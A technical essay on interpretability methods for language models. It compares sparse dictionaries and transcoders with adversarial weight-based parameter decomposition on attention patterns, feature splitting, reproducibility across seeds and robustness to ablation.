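On their small language model, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the number in their main decomposition. The number active at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, transcoders used nearly all their latents, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. This result extends the thought experiment to the layers of a language model, which are not simple linear maps and so fall outside what the argument strictly covers.

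The two descriptions of the linear layer conflict if the latents are claimed to be separate pieces of the layer. When an input lies 40 degrees away from one of the 12 latents, a different latent handles it. If the first latent were a separate piece of the layer, deleting that piece would not change the output for this input. But subtracting the matching rank-one piece from the real matrix changes the output by 77% of the input's length, so the latent does not correspond to a removable part of the weights. The weaker claim that the latent describes a common kind of activation makes no prediction about deleting weights, so it does not conflict with this result.

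In a footnote to *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), Mendel, who later worked on attribution-based parameter decomposition, argues that a dataset contains far more structure than a model uses, and that an interpretability method may pick out structure the model doesn't use. If the inputs to the linear layer really did fall into 12 groups, 12 latents would describe the inputs very well but would be a poor account of the layer, which treats all 12 groups alike.

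The weight description is also incomplete, because a single d-dimensional component reveals little about what information passes through the layer. In the version of the toy model with an identity matrix in the middle, five features pass through that matrix. Its two pieces do not show this, but the five components of the matrix before it do. Parameter decomposition can therefore recover the features there, but only from the weights that produce them, not from the layer that passes them on.

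### Attention to the previous token

Many language models have an attention head that attends mainly to the token just before the current one. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, head 1 in layer 1 (counting from zero) places about 60% of its attention on that token. The usual account would call it the model's previous-token head, although other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token a good deal.

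Features add little to an explanation of how the network attends to the previous token. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed, so this behaviour does not appear in them as a feature. Sparse dictionaries also suit properties present on only a few inputs, while this behaviour occurs almost everywhere.

The adversarial method gives a different answer from the usual one because its subcomponents can span several attention heads. A layer's query matrix contains the query matrices of all six heads, so one subcomponent, which reads a single direction in the residual stream, can write to the queries of every head. The same is true of keys. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute most of the previous-token behaviour to one pair, query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329, which have the largest weights of any query and key subcomponents in the layer. Their weights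 are largest in head 1 but also substantial in other heads.

To measure how such a pair affects attention, the researchers split each attention score into contributions from pairs. In head h, the score between position i and an earlier position j is

Z^h = Σ_c,c′ (v_c · x_i) · [(u_c^h)ᵀ R_τ u_c′^h] · (v_c′ · x_j)

where u_c^h is the part of subcomponent c's write vector that belongs to head h, and τ is the offset, the number of positions between i and j. The matrix R_τ comes from the model's way of encoding position, which rotates queries and keys relative to each other by an amount that depends on the offset. The expression in square brackets does not depend on the text. After correcting for scale and sign, it becomes the static interaction strength:

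S^h(c, c′, τ) = s_c s_c′ ‖v_c‖ ‖v_c′‖ (u_c^h)ᵀ R_τ u_c′^h

The sign s_c is 1 or −1, depending on whether the subcomponent's average activation is positive or negative on the tokens where it is important, so a positive strength means the pair usually raises the attention score. Suppose both write vectors are (1, 0) in a head, the other factors are 1, and each step of offset adds a rotation of 30 degrees. The strength is then 0.87 at an offset of one, zero at three and −0.5 at four. This pair would favour recent tokens, whatever they were. Before comparing heads, the researchers subtract each head's average strength and divide by its standard deviation, because every head has its own softmax.

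Subcomponents 316 and 329 behave much like this example. Their interaction is strong at small offsets and weak or negative at larger ones, in head 1 and in other heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated query subcomponent 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on average attention. Removing only the pair's contribution to the scores also destroyed the attention to recent tokens.

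That last result matters because query subcomponent 316 also interacts with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words. This pair directs attention to phrase boundaries, often further back than the previous token. Ablating the query subcomponent disrupts both behaviours, so it doesn't isolate the previous-token pair. Removing one pair's contribution isolates that pair and shows where the attention comes from, but it doesn't measure how much the model's predictions depend on that attention.

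The spread over heads also comes partly from the method. Pieces that read the same direction can merge into one even if they write to different heads. If two such pieces are needed on nearly every token, merging them halves their contribution to the importance loss. As the researchers acknowledge, large weights in several heads are therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism; the offset pattern and the ablations are better evidence.

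Query subcomponent 316 is important on 96.7% of tokens and key subcomponent 329 on 99.8%. They are closer to a default setting for the whole layer than to mechanisms that the network uses on some inputs and not others. The method's preference for sparse parts does little to explain why they should be separate from the rest.

A change of coordinates can mostly reconcile the accounts by heads and by pairs. In a table of contributions with a row for each head and a column for each pair, removing a head deletes a row and removing a pair deletes a column, and both accounts can describe either operation. The heads also remain useful for explaining what the layer copies. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads' value matrices read and found that they overlap little more than those of random matrices, and sometimes less. This is weak evidence that the heads copy different information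 from the same recent tokens.

The two descriptions conflict only if someone claims that head 1 alone is responsible for the behaviour. One could test that claim by removing the pair from every head except head 1. If the claim is true, the model's predictions should hardly change. If they get much worse, the usual account has left out part of the mechanism.

### Verbs that matter only after "it" or "there"

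Another query subcomponent in the same layer responds to forms of "to be" and other linking verbs, such as "seems" and "becomes", but it doesn't always matter for the output. Its causal importance is usually low after words such as "he" and "they", and high after "it" or "there". Someone who looked only at its activation would probably describe it as a linking-verb feature and miss this difference.

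Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to the key subcomponents it interacts with. One responds to "it" and another mainly to "there", but also to "here" and "it". A query changes the attention score only if a matching key is present, so the verb alone is not enough. The detector is also rather crude, because a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

The two descriptions of this subcomponent lead to different predictions. If it handles linking verbs in general, removing it should affect predictions after "he is" as well as after "it is". If the importance values are right, only the predictions after "it is" should change much. Inferring what a part does from what activates it would be a mistake, but an account based on features could avoid the conflict by adding the interaction between the verb and the earlier word, the kind of explanation that Kamath and colleagues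 developed for attention.

### Why the Einstein latent points towards physics

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied a dictionary of 49,152 latents for one layer of GPT-2 small. They trained a second sparse autoencoder on the latents' write directions. This autoencoder described each direction as a combination of about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein was a combination of meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words that start with a capital E.

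Leask and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty produces such combinations. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary can describe every coloured shape with six latents, two of them active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one active at a time. The larger dictionary is sparser, but its latents combine simpler features. If the network's weights handle colour and shape separately, a faithful parameter decomposition should find six components. Nine components, one for each combination, would fail for the same reason as the 12 pieces of the linear map.

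This explains why there might be a latent for Einstein, but not why the network places related things in similar directions. Superposition doesn't explain that either. According to Mendel, superposition attributes overlap between features to a shortage of dimensions, so their arrangement should not matter. Yet researchers have found the days of the week arranged in order round a circle. Mendel thinks such structure is common. One of those researchers replied that most groups of latents had no obviously interesting shape, among 500 in GPT-2 small and about 2,000 in another model.

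Braun and colleagues conjecture that the network applies its physics mechanisms along the physics direction, which would explain this. A component that reads this direction would also respond to Einstein, so the network would not have to learn his connection to each physics topic separately. Similarly, Cao and colleagues found a subcomponent for women's names in the indirect object circuit but none for Mary. The conjecture is plausible, but Braun and colleagues tested their method on toy networks that have no features with related meanings, so those experiments provide no evidence for it.

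A rival explanation is that the arrangement reflects the data. Mendel imagines a space in which the distance between two sentences matches the difference in their meaning. Sentences about blue boats would lie near sentences about other boats and about other blue things. A sparse autoencoder might find these clusters, but they would result from how the space is organised and would not be the units the network computes with. Similarly, Einstein might lie close to physics simply because texts about him resemble texts about physics.

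Removing the physics components from the model could help to decide between these explanations. If the conjecture is right, the model should become worse at predicting text about Einstein's physics and about other physicists, but the removal should have little effect on its knowledge that Einstein was German. If the overlap only reflects the data, the removal might make little difference to the model's predictions of text about Einstein. Measuring activations would not distinguish the explanations, because the two directions overlap and a component that reads the physics direction would respond to Einstein in either case.

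Even if the conjecture is right, features and weight components would differ here mainly in how finely they divide the network. The Einstein latent would combine several directions, with different components reading different ones. Removing those directions together should have about the same effect as removing the latent. The match may be imperfect, because the meta-latents account for only 55% of the variation in the dictionary's write directions. Some of the remaining variation may be error, but some may be information specific to Einstein that no combination of broader parts can supply.

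## Whether a decomposition comes out the same each time

Comparing two descriptions of a network assumes that each method gives a definite description. If a method finds the network's real parts, it should find the same ones when someone runs it again with a larger dictionary or a different random seed (the number that sets the random values training starts from). Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the parts are real, because a method that always returned the individual neurons would give the same result every time, and neurons make poor parts. But disagreement counts against any claim to have found the one correct list of parts, since two different lists can't both be correct.

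### What determines the parts

The two-by-two identity matrix is the sum of two rank-one pieces, one that reads and writes the direction (1, 0) and one that reads and writes (0, 1). It is also the sum of two pieces that do the same for (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The two pairs are equally faithful and equally simple, so neither criterion can be used to choose between them.

Which pair a method chooses can depend on the inputs. Suppose every input lies on one of the axes, like (1, 0) or (0, 3). With the first pair, each input needs only one piece, because the other outputs zero. With the second pair, the input (1, 0) needs both, since one piece contributes (0.36, 0.48) and the other (0.64, −0.48). A method that favors fewer active pieces will therefore choose the first pair. If the inputs lay along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) instead, it would choose the second, although the matrix is the same.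 If the inputs point in every direction, neither pair needs fewer active pieces, so the choice depends on chance.

The parts a decomposition finds depend on the data as well as the weights. Braun and colleagues expect the read vectors of components to line up with activations that occur, and the write vectors to line up with directions that affect the output. Their method ignores all other directions. Decomposing the same network on English prose and then on computer code could therefore produce two different lists of parts.

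The data also affect how subcomponents are grouped, because Bushnaq and colleagues' clustering formula merges those that are often important at the same positions. Subcomponents for opening and closing tags might be merged on web pages but not on general text.

A decomposition can reasonably depend on the data, because a mechanism is supposed to be something the network uses, and the network uses different mechanisms on different texts. A list of parts should therefore come with a description of the data used to find it. Dependence on the random seed is more troubling, because the parts then differ even though the weights and the data are the same.

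### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger sparse autoencoder into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. The latents need no conversion because both autoencoders describe the same activations as a sum of contributions.

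Suppose the true activation vector is (2, 1) and the smaller dictionary rebuilds it as (2, 0). Adding a latent that contributes (0, 1) removes the error. That latent is novel because it carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. Adding a latent that contributes (2, 0) instead counts the same information twice, which gives (4, 0) and raises the squared error from 1 to 5. Leask and colleagues call this a reconstruction latent. It improves the smaller dictionary only if it replaces the latents it duplicates.

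They used eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so on GPT-2 they counted a latent in a larger autoencoder as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the latents in the 1,536-latent autoencoder were novel compared with the 768-latent one. One responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice as much as the larger autoencoder's error.

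The researchers turned the smallest dictionary step by step into one with 12,288 latents by adding novel latents and then swapping groups of reconstruction latents. Reconstruction improved on average at each step. Some of the error in smaller dictionaries therefore comes from information they leave out altogether.

Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, because their latents are often not atomic, as the Einstein latent showed. Leask and colleagues tested whether meta-latents made sense by giving a language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking it to choose the right latent from five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with those of the ordinary latents and retrained the encoder,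 the fit became only slightly worse.

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". Because of these latents, the dictionaries don't form a tree in which broad latents only split into narrower ones. Such a tree would have let us treat the dictionaries as coarser and finer versions of one description. Leask and colleagues conclude that no size gives a complete dictionary of atomic features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

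### Dictionaries from different seeds

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust to a change of random seed at three layers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement between seeds. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same text in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

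Two dictionaries can contain the same latents in a different order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each latent with a unique partner and maximizes the average similarity. They ran it once on the read directions and once on the write directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. This threshold is fairly lenient, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but two random directions in several hundred dimensions are almost at right angles. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

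Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. The best fit to this trend came from assuming that some latents would remain unmatched however many seeds were used.

Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict quite accurately where the latent was active. The most similar latent in the other autoencoder's dictionary responded to fragments of words. A researcher who trained only that autoencoder might never have learned that the first latent was possible.

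Paulo and Belrose also explain why earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in both runs. Those studies used smaller dictionaries and the standard ReLU design with a penalty on total activation. In the new experiments, dictionaries with that design also agreed more across seeds than those with the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of latents active. Longer training increased the overlap, while having more latents active reduced it. Larger dictionaries also overlapped less, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that a sufficiently large dictionary will contain the true features.

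In June 2026, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked which latents fail to reappear and how much they matter. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and gave every latent in a chosen run a reappearance rate:

p = (number of other runs that contain a match) / 95

A match again meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, this time between write directions only. A latent with a match in 76 of the other runs has a rate of 0.8. The average rate was about 0.75, but few latents had a rate close to that. Many appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none.

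Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if its rate was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers compared removing a set of stable latents with removing four times as many unstable ones. Removing the stable latents did far more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable descriptions and 32.0% of the stable ones. The latents that depend on the seed therefore tend to respond to bits of spelling and punctuation.

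This makes the earlier result less worrying, because a researcher interested in the model's main computations will mostly look at latents that other runs would also find. The unstable latents had some structure too. Their directions concentrated in a part of activation space that was similar from run to run, and a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one run did almost as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that each run recovers the same region but different directions within it. They produced the same effect in an artificial model whose true features they knew, where autoencoders recovered the right subspace but not the individual features.

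The simplest case is the identity matrix with inputs in every direction, where two runs can both find the plane but end up with different axes. The comparison with GPT-2 is only approximate, because its unstable latents spread over an effective 59 to 65% of the available dimensions. Even two random subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal, so identifying the subspace gives much less information about a latent than identifying a plane would.

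Gerasimov and colleagues made a more stable dictionary by pooling latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates, and starting a new autoencoder from the ones most likely to reappear. After brief training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. However, further training moved some latents back towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. Selecting latents that reappear also guarantees a more stable dictionary, so its stability is not independent evidence that the latents are the network's own. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) reaches the related conclusion that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

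### More room for subcomponents

The adversarial method behaves differently. As the earlier comparison with transcoders showed, the number of subcomponents it used hardly changed when Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many available. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed roughly constant, so the method did not keep the count stable by giving a worse description. The researchers report the same pattern in every other model they have decomposed, including toy networks and a language model trained on simple stories.

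The number depends on the definition of "in use". The count of 6,500 to 7,000 includes subcomponents that are active at least once in a million tokens. Another threshold, based on average causal importance, gave 9,972 for the main decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer the average because many subcomponents have tiny, meaningless activations that make it hard to choose a cutoff for the other measure.

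To look for splitting directly, they also took each part in a small decomposition and counted the parts in a larger one whose write vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with its own. A part with more than one match has probably split. In a per-layer transcoder with about 4,000 latents, 57.0% of the latents had more than one match in a transcoder with about 32,000. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest adversarial decomposition had more than one match in the largest. The transcoders and the decompositions both grew by a factor of eight, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

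The 2.7% figure could be low because nearly every subcomponent had exactly one match in the larger decomposition, which would be a very good result for the method, or because most had no match at all. Bushnaq and colleagues note that their decompositions of different sizes had low similarity to one another, which points to the second explanation. Together with the flat count, the figure is good evidence that extra capacity does not cause splitting, but not that the larger decomposition contains the same parts as the smaller one.

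### Five runs of the adversarial method

In an appendix to the same paper, Bushnaq and colleagues compare runs that differ only in their random seed. They ran the adversarial method and four kinds of transcoder five times each. Some of the transcoders were trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's activations, and others to reproduce the model's final output, as the adversarial method does. For each part in one run, they found the most similar part in another, then averaged the similarities. A score of 1 would mean that every part reappeared exactly.

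| Parts compared between runs | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.61 |
| Subcomponents, read vectors | 0.52 |
| Subcomponents, write vectors | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the output | 0.35 |
| Subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
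| Subcomponents, whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 |
| Read or write vectors before training | 0.13 |
| Rank-one matrices before training | 0.01 |

Transcoders, which are activation-based, agree much more across seeds when trained in the usual way than the adversarial method's subcomponents do. Those subcomponents are far more alike across runs than they were before training, so the method is finding something in the network, but a typical subcomponent has no close counterpart in another run. The average similarity for write vectors is 0.48, below the 0.5 that counted as a match in the splitting test.

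The score for whole matrices makes the match look worse than it is, because the cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read vectors and their write vectors. If each pair of vectors has a similarity of 0.5, the matrices score only 0.25. The same average could also result from half of the subcomponents reappearing exactly and the rest not at all, or from all of them reappearing roughly. Paulo and Belrose found two distinct groups when they plotted the similarities of individual latents, and a similar plot for subcomponents would be more informative than the average.

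Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the fairer comparison is with transcoders trained on the output, which agree slightly less than the subcomponents' read and write vectors. This is reasonable, and it suggests that much of the gap comes from the training target rather than from the choice between activations and weights, since a target at every layer constrains the parts more tightly than a target at the end. The transcoders also had only about 4,000 latents, and if Paulo and Belrose's finding carries over, larger transcoders would agree less.

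But if, as this defence holds, training on the output leaves the parts loosely determined, the adversarial method's criteria may not be enough to pick out one set. The obvious remedy is to train the subcomponents to reproduce the hidden activations as well. Bushnaq and colleagues trained one decomposition this way, and its error on those activations fell from 0.41 to 0.33, but they report no seed-comparison score for it. They don't normally use this target because the subcomponents would then also reproduce noise from superposition.

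### Why a stable count does not mean stable parts

For the 2×2 identity matrix with inputs in every direction, a rank-one method would return two pieces on every run. It would still return two if it were allowed 20 or 200, as long as it required the unneeded ones to be removable in any combination. But one run might return pieces along the axes, and another might return pieces along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Ignoring signs, the highest cosine similarity between a piece from one run and a piece from the other would be 0.8 for the vectors and 0.64 for the matrices.

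Runs differ more as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose a layer contains a linear step in 50 dimensions, and each run divides it along 50 randomly chosen perpendicular directions. The average similarity between a piece from one run and its closest match in another would be only about 0.35, even though the pieces in each run add up to the same matrix. Both runs recover the real component, which is the 50-dimensional step, and differ only in how they cut it into rank-one pieces that have no meaning of their own.

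This could explain some of the low scores in the table. If it explained most of them, grouping the subcomponents into larger components should have restored the agreement, but the grouped components score 0.32, only slightly above the 0.28 for single subcomponents. This result is weak evidence because the researchers did not tune the grouping carefully. A better test would compare the subspaces that groups of subcomponents read from and write to, much as Gerasimov and colleagues did for latents.

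Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give the seed comparison. They think it quite possible that a network has many equally good, mechanistically faithful decompositions rather than one set of true mechanisms. They reason that neural networks learn well partly because many different solutions work. But the fact that many sets of weights could perform a task does not imply that one network with fixed weights has many equally good decompositions. Their seed results are more direct evidence, and are consistent with the multiple explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for tiny networks.

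Another possibility is that training fails to find the best decomposition. The two explanations predict different losses. If one run had clearly lower losses than the others, its parts would be the better candidates, and improved training might make the runs agree. If runs with different parts all did equally well, the method's criteria would give no reason to prefer one. Bushnaq and colleagues call agreement across seeds desirable but put mechanistic faithfulness first. That is sensible if the goal is an accurate description of a network, but it weakens the claim to have found the only correct one.

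### Rewriting the weights

Different weights can also compute exactly the same thing, and one would hope for the same parts in each version. An attention head is a simple example. If the model does not use rotary encoding, the position-dependent rotation of queries and keys, one can multiply a head's queries by any invertible matrix M and undo the change in its keys:

W_Q′ = M W_Q

W_K′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K

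(W_Q′ x_i) · (W_K′ x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ Mᵀ (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K x_j = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

The entries of both matrices may look completely different, but every attention score is the same.

Weight components carry over to the changed network. A query subcomponent that reads v and writes u still reads v but now writes Mu, and a key subcomponent that writes u′ now writes (M⁻¹)ᵀu′. For example, suppose the query subcomponent writes (2, 1) and the key subcomponent writes (1, 3), which have a dot product of 5. If M doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, they write (4, 0.5) and (0.5, 6), and the dot product is still 5. The new subcomponents add up to the new matrices, and removing any of them, wholly or partly, has the same effect as before. Their causal importances can therefore stay the same, and so can every loss in the adversarial method except the small penalty on the remainder, which depends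 on the size of individual weights. Training might still take a different path and end with different subcomponents, but there is no reason to prefer them under these criteria.

Bushnaq and colleagues' model uses rotary encoding, which places a rotation between M and its inverse, so they cancel only if M commutes with the rotation at every offset. This leaves far fewer ways to rewrite the head. With or without rotary encoding, rewriting the head does not affect dictionaries trained on the residual stream, because the stream does not change. A dictionary trained on the queries could change, since stretching some directions gives errors along them more weight in the training loss.

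Splitting a computation across layers can change the number of pieces in a parameter decomposition even when the network's behavior stays the same. Suppose one MLP layer reads a direction v and adds u ReLU(v · x) to the residual stream. In a second network, two successive layers each add half of that amount. If u and v are at right angles, the first layer's output does not alter what the second layer reads, so the two networks behave identically. The first network uses two rank-one pieces for the computation, one in an input matrix and one in an output matrix, while the second uses four.

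With the 8 bits per piece and 10 bits per label from the earlier example, the description length in Braun and colleagues' first method rises from 26 bits to 42. The adversarial method would mark four subcomponents as important instead of two. This bias towards single layers can lead to different parts for two networks that carry out essentially the same algorithm, but it does not make the result vary from run to run for a single network with fixed weights. A cross-layer transcoder handles this example better because a single latent can read v once and write half of u to each layer, so it describes both networks with one part.

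## How each decomposition holds up when the network is altered

Five runs of the adversarial method produced five different lists of subcomponents. This would matter less if every list led to correct predictions about the effects of altering the network. Removing a part that the network uses on an input should change the output, unless another part does the same job, and removing a part that it doesn't use should change nothing. Features and weight components both lead to such predictions about the same network, so altering it is the natural way to compare them. Activity alone doesn't show that the network uses a latent, because a latent can be active on every text about physics even if no later layer uses it.

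Researchers can test a decomposition by altering the network in two ways. They can replace a piece of the network with its description and see whether the whole still works, which tests whether the description computes the same thing as the piece. They can also remove or change something in the original network and compare the result with what the description led them to expect. Either test can show that a decomposition is wrong, but neither can prove that it is the only correct one, since Méloux and colleagues found many explanations of one tiny network that passed such tests perfectly.

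### Transcoders in unfamiliar conditions

Bushnaq and colleagues ran a test of the first kind on their four-layer language model. They trained transcoders to match the model's final output, as their own method does, and replaced the MLP layers with them. Replacing all four layers at once requires choosing each transcoder's input. Clean inputs come from the residual stream as the original model computes it, while error-propagating inputs come from a stream that already contains the errors of the earlier transcoders. A third option is to replace only one layer at a time. If each transcoder reproduced its layer's computation exactly, the choice would make little difference.

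It made a very large difference. The table shows how much cross-entropy loss rose when the researchers tested per-layer transcoders in the conditions they were trained for and in other conditions.

| Parts and training conditions | Tested in the same conditions | Tested in other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, clean inputs | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders, error-propagating inputs | as low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
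| Transcoders, one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four layers) |
| Weight subcomponents | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The original model's loss is 2.71, which means it typically gives the correct token a probability of 6.7%. A rise of 0.18 in loss lowers this probability to 5.6%, and a rise of 3.5 lowers it to 0.2%. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern as the per-layer ones.

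A transcoder trained on inputs that contain an earlier transcoder's error can learn to correct that error as well as do its own layer's job. Suppose the first layer should produce 10 but its transcoder produces 8, and the second layer doubles its input, so the correct final value is 20. A second transcoder trained on the 8 learns to multiply by 2.5 to return 20. If it later receives the clean value of 10, it returns 25. A transcoder trained on clean inputs correctly learns to double 10, but it returns 16 when it receives 8.

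Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of approximating the original layers faithfully. This seems right for the transcoders trained on error-propagating inputs. The subcomponents can't compensate as easily, because they add up to the original weights and work through the original nonlinearities. However, the best transcoders outperformed the subcomponents in the conditions they were trained for. With an average of 16 active latents per layer, those trained on clean inputs raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the subcomponents. The researchers see the difference as an expected drawback of faithfulness.

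This comparison warrants caution. Researchers usually train transcoders to reproduce each layer's own output, not the model's final output, so the worst figures in the table belong to an unusual kind of transcoder. The transcoders trained on one layer at a time are closest to the usual kind, and they were the most robust. The subcomponents were also trained under conditions that covered those in the test, since training masked random subsets of the matrices. Training transcoders on a random mixture of the three conditions would show how much of their brittleness comes from the narrow training rather than from the parts themselves.

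The subcomponents' results are also a little odd. Replacing one layer should do less harm than replacing four, yet it raised the loss by at least 0.32 in every condition, while keeping only the important subcomponents in all the attention and MLP matrices raised it by only 0.23 (from 2.71 to 2.94). The subcomponents' stability is still an advantage over the transcoders in this test, but their performance was consistently mediocre.

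### Stronger attacks on the subcomponents

The adversarial method is meant to produce subcomponents that can be removed, wholly or partly, wherever their causal importance is low. During training, its search for harmful masks takes three steps on each batch of text. To test the result against longer searches, Bushnaq and colleagues started new ones on 128 texts. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320.

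The last two figures are extremely bad. The model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the altered model was much worse than that, because it gave almost no probability to the tokens to which the original model assigned high probability. The search produced this result by weakening only parts that the method had classified as at least partly removable.

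At 20 steps the damage was much milder, and the researchers were surprised that the altered model's text was not entirely nonsensical. An otherwise identical decomposition without adversarial training did worse, especially when most of each unimportant subcomponent was removed. The rule that unneeded parts must be removable in any combination separates this method from a lookup table, but a hard enough search finds combinations that break the rule badly.

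### How much robustness is enough

Bushnaq and colleagues say they want more robustness, but not complete robustness, because an unlimited search could line up the noise from unused circuits. In the earlier example with 10,000 unimportant subcomponents, the most harmful choice changes a token's score by 50, but only on one text. On another text, where the subcomponents' effects have different signs, keeping the same 5,000 typically changes the score by only about 0.7 in either direction. A mask tuned to noise therefore does little harm beyond the input it was tuned on, while a real flaw in the decomposition does harm on many inputs.

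The researchers illustrate this with someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology by weakening the subcomponents that matter only on biological texts. This choice might happen to match the noise on an unrelated sentence, but it would then spoil the model's predictions only on that sentence. With a flawed decomposition, the edit could spoil predictions on many unrelated texts. The researchers therefore propose, as a practical standard, that a decomposition is robust enough if people using it are unlikely to make a harmful ablation.

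The results of the longer searches are hard to explain as accidents so rare that it is reasonable to ignore them. The evaluation makes the search treat each subcomponent the same way on all 128 texts so that it can't exploit the noise on one of them. A divergence of 40 averaged over 128 texts therefore looks more like a flaw in the decomposition than bad luck, although with nearly 39,000 subcomponents to adjust, the search may still have tuned its choice to that batch. Applying the same masks to new texts would show which explanation is right. If the divergence fell close to zero, the search had mostly exploited noise, and if it stayed high, the decomposition was wrong about which parts the model needs.

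Whether a decomposition meets the practical standard also depends on its use. Editing one subcomponent is a very small change, so robustness to 20 steps of search may be more than enough. Explaining the whole network requires robustness to a much more demanding set of ablations, because the output on each input has to stay the same when the parts that matter on that input are combined with those that matter on thousands of others. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

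Any limit on the number of search steps is arbitrary, because nothing about the network distinguishes 20 steps from 40, and the researchers advise more steps for deeper models. They mention that the search could concentrate on combinations of the subcomponents that matter on other texts in the same batch. This could lead to a better standard, because people need to combine those subcomponents when they build a larger explanation. If a decomposition passed this test on new texts, however long the search, people would be justified in using it for that purpose. Someone would still have to decide how large a change in the output to tolerate. Bushnaq and colleagues accept in a footnote that the "inactive" circuits are somewhat involved in computing the output, and that leaving them out makes a description mostly rather than completely faithful.

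### Two circuits for closing a bracket

The choice of ablations also determines how large a circuit appears to be. In the bracket example mentioned earlier, the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied closes an angle bracket after "u , v" with a probability of 0.547. They kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importance values for this one prediction, with a penalty that pushed as many as possible to zero. This left 14 subcomponents when each importance value served directly as the mask, so that everything judged unimportant was off, but 158 when the prediction also had to hold up under random masks and a four-step search for harmful ones.

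The 14 subcomponents are enough to predict the closing bracket when all the others are off, but they fail completely when the others take harmful values. The penalty was twice as strong for the smaller graph, which could explain some of the difference in size. The effect of the penalty was probably small, because another graph, for closing the bracket after "u" alone, had 162 subcomponents under the stronger penalty and the stricter rule.

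Both graphs correctly identify some of the parts that matter in the original model. In both, the same two subcomponents contribute most to the closing bracket, one in the third MLP layer and one in the fourth. Deleting the third-layer subcomponent from the original model lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.243, deleting the fourth-layer one lowered it to 0.158, and deleting both lowered it to 0.046. The model then gave higher probabilities to other closing marks, such as a round bracket, which suggests that it still represented that something was open but not which mark had opened it.

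The small graph is misleading about how the information gets there. The main path the researchers trace through it uses attention only in the third layer. In the large graph, information also travels through the second and fourth attention layers, and part of what the third layer does depends on what it receives from the second. When the researchers deleted the relevant subcomponents in the second attention layer, the original model's prediction collapsed, which supports the large graph on this point. Someone who relied on the main path in the small graph would have expected little effect.

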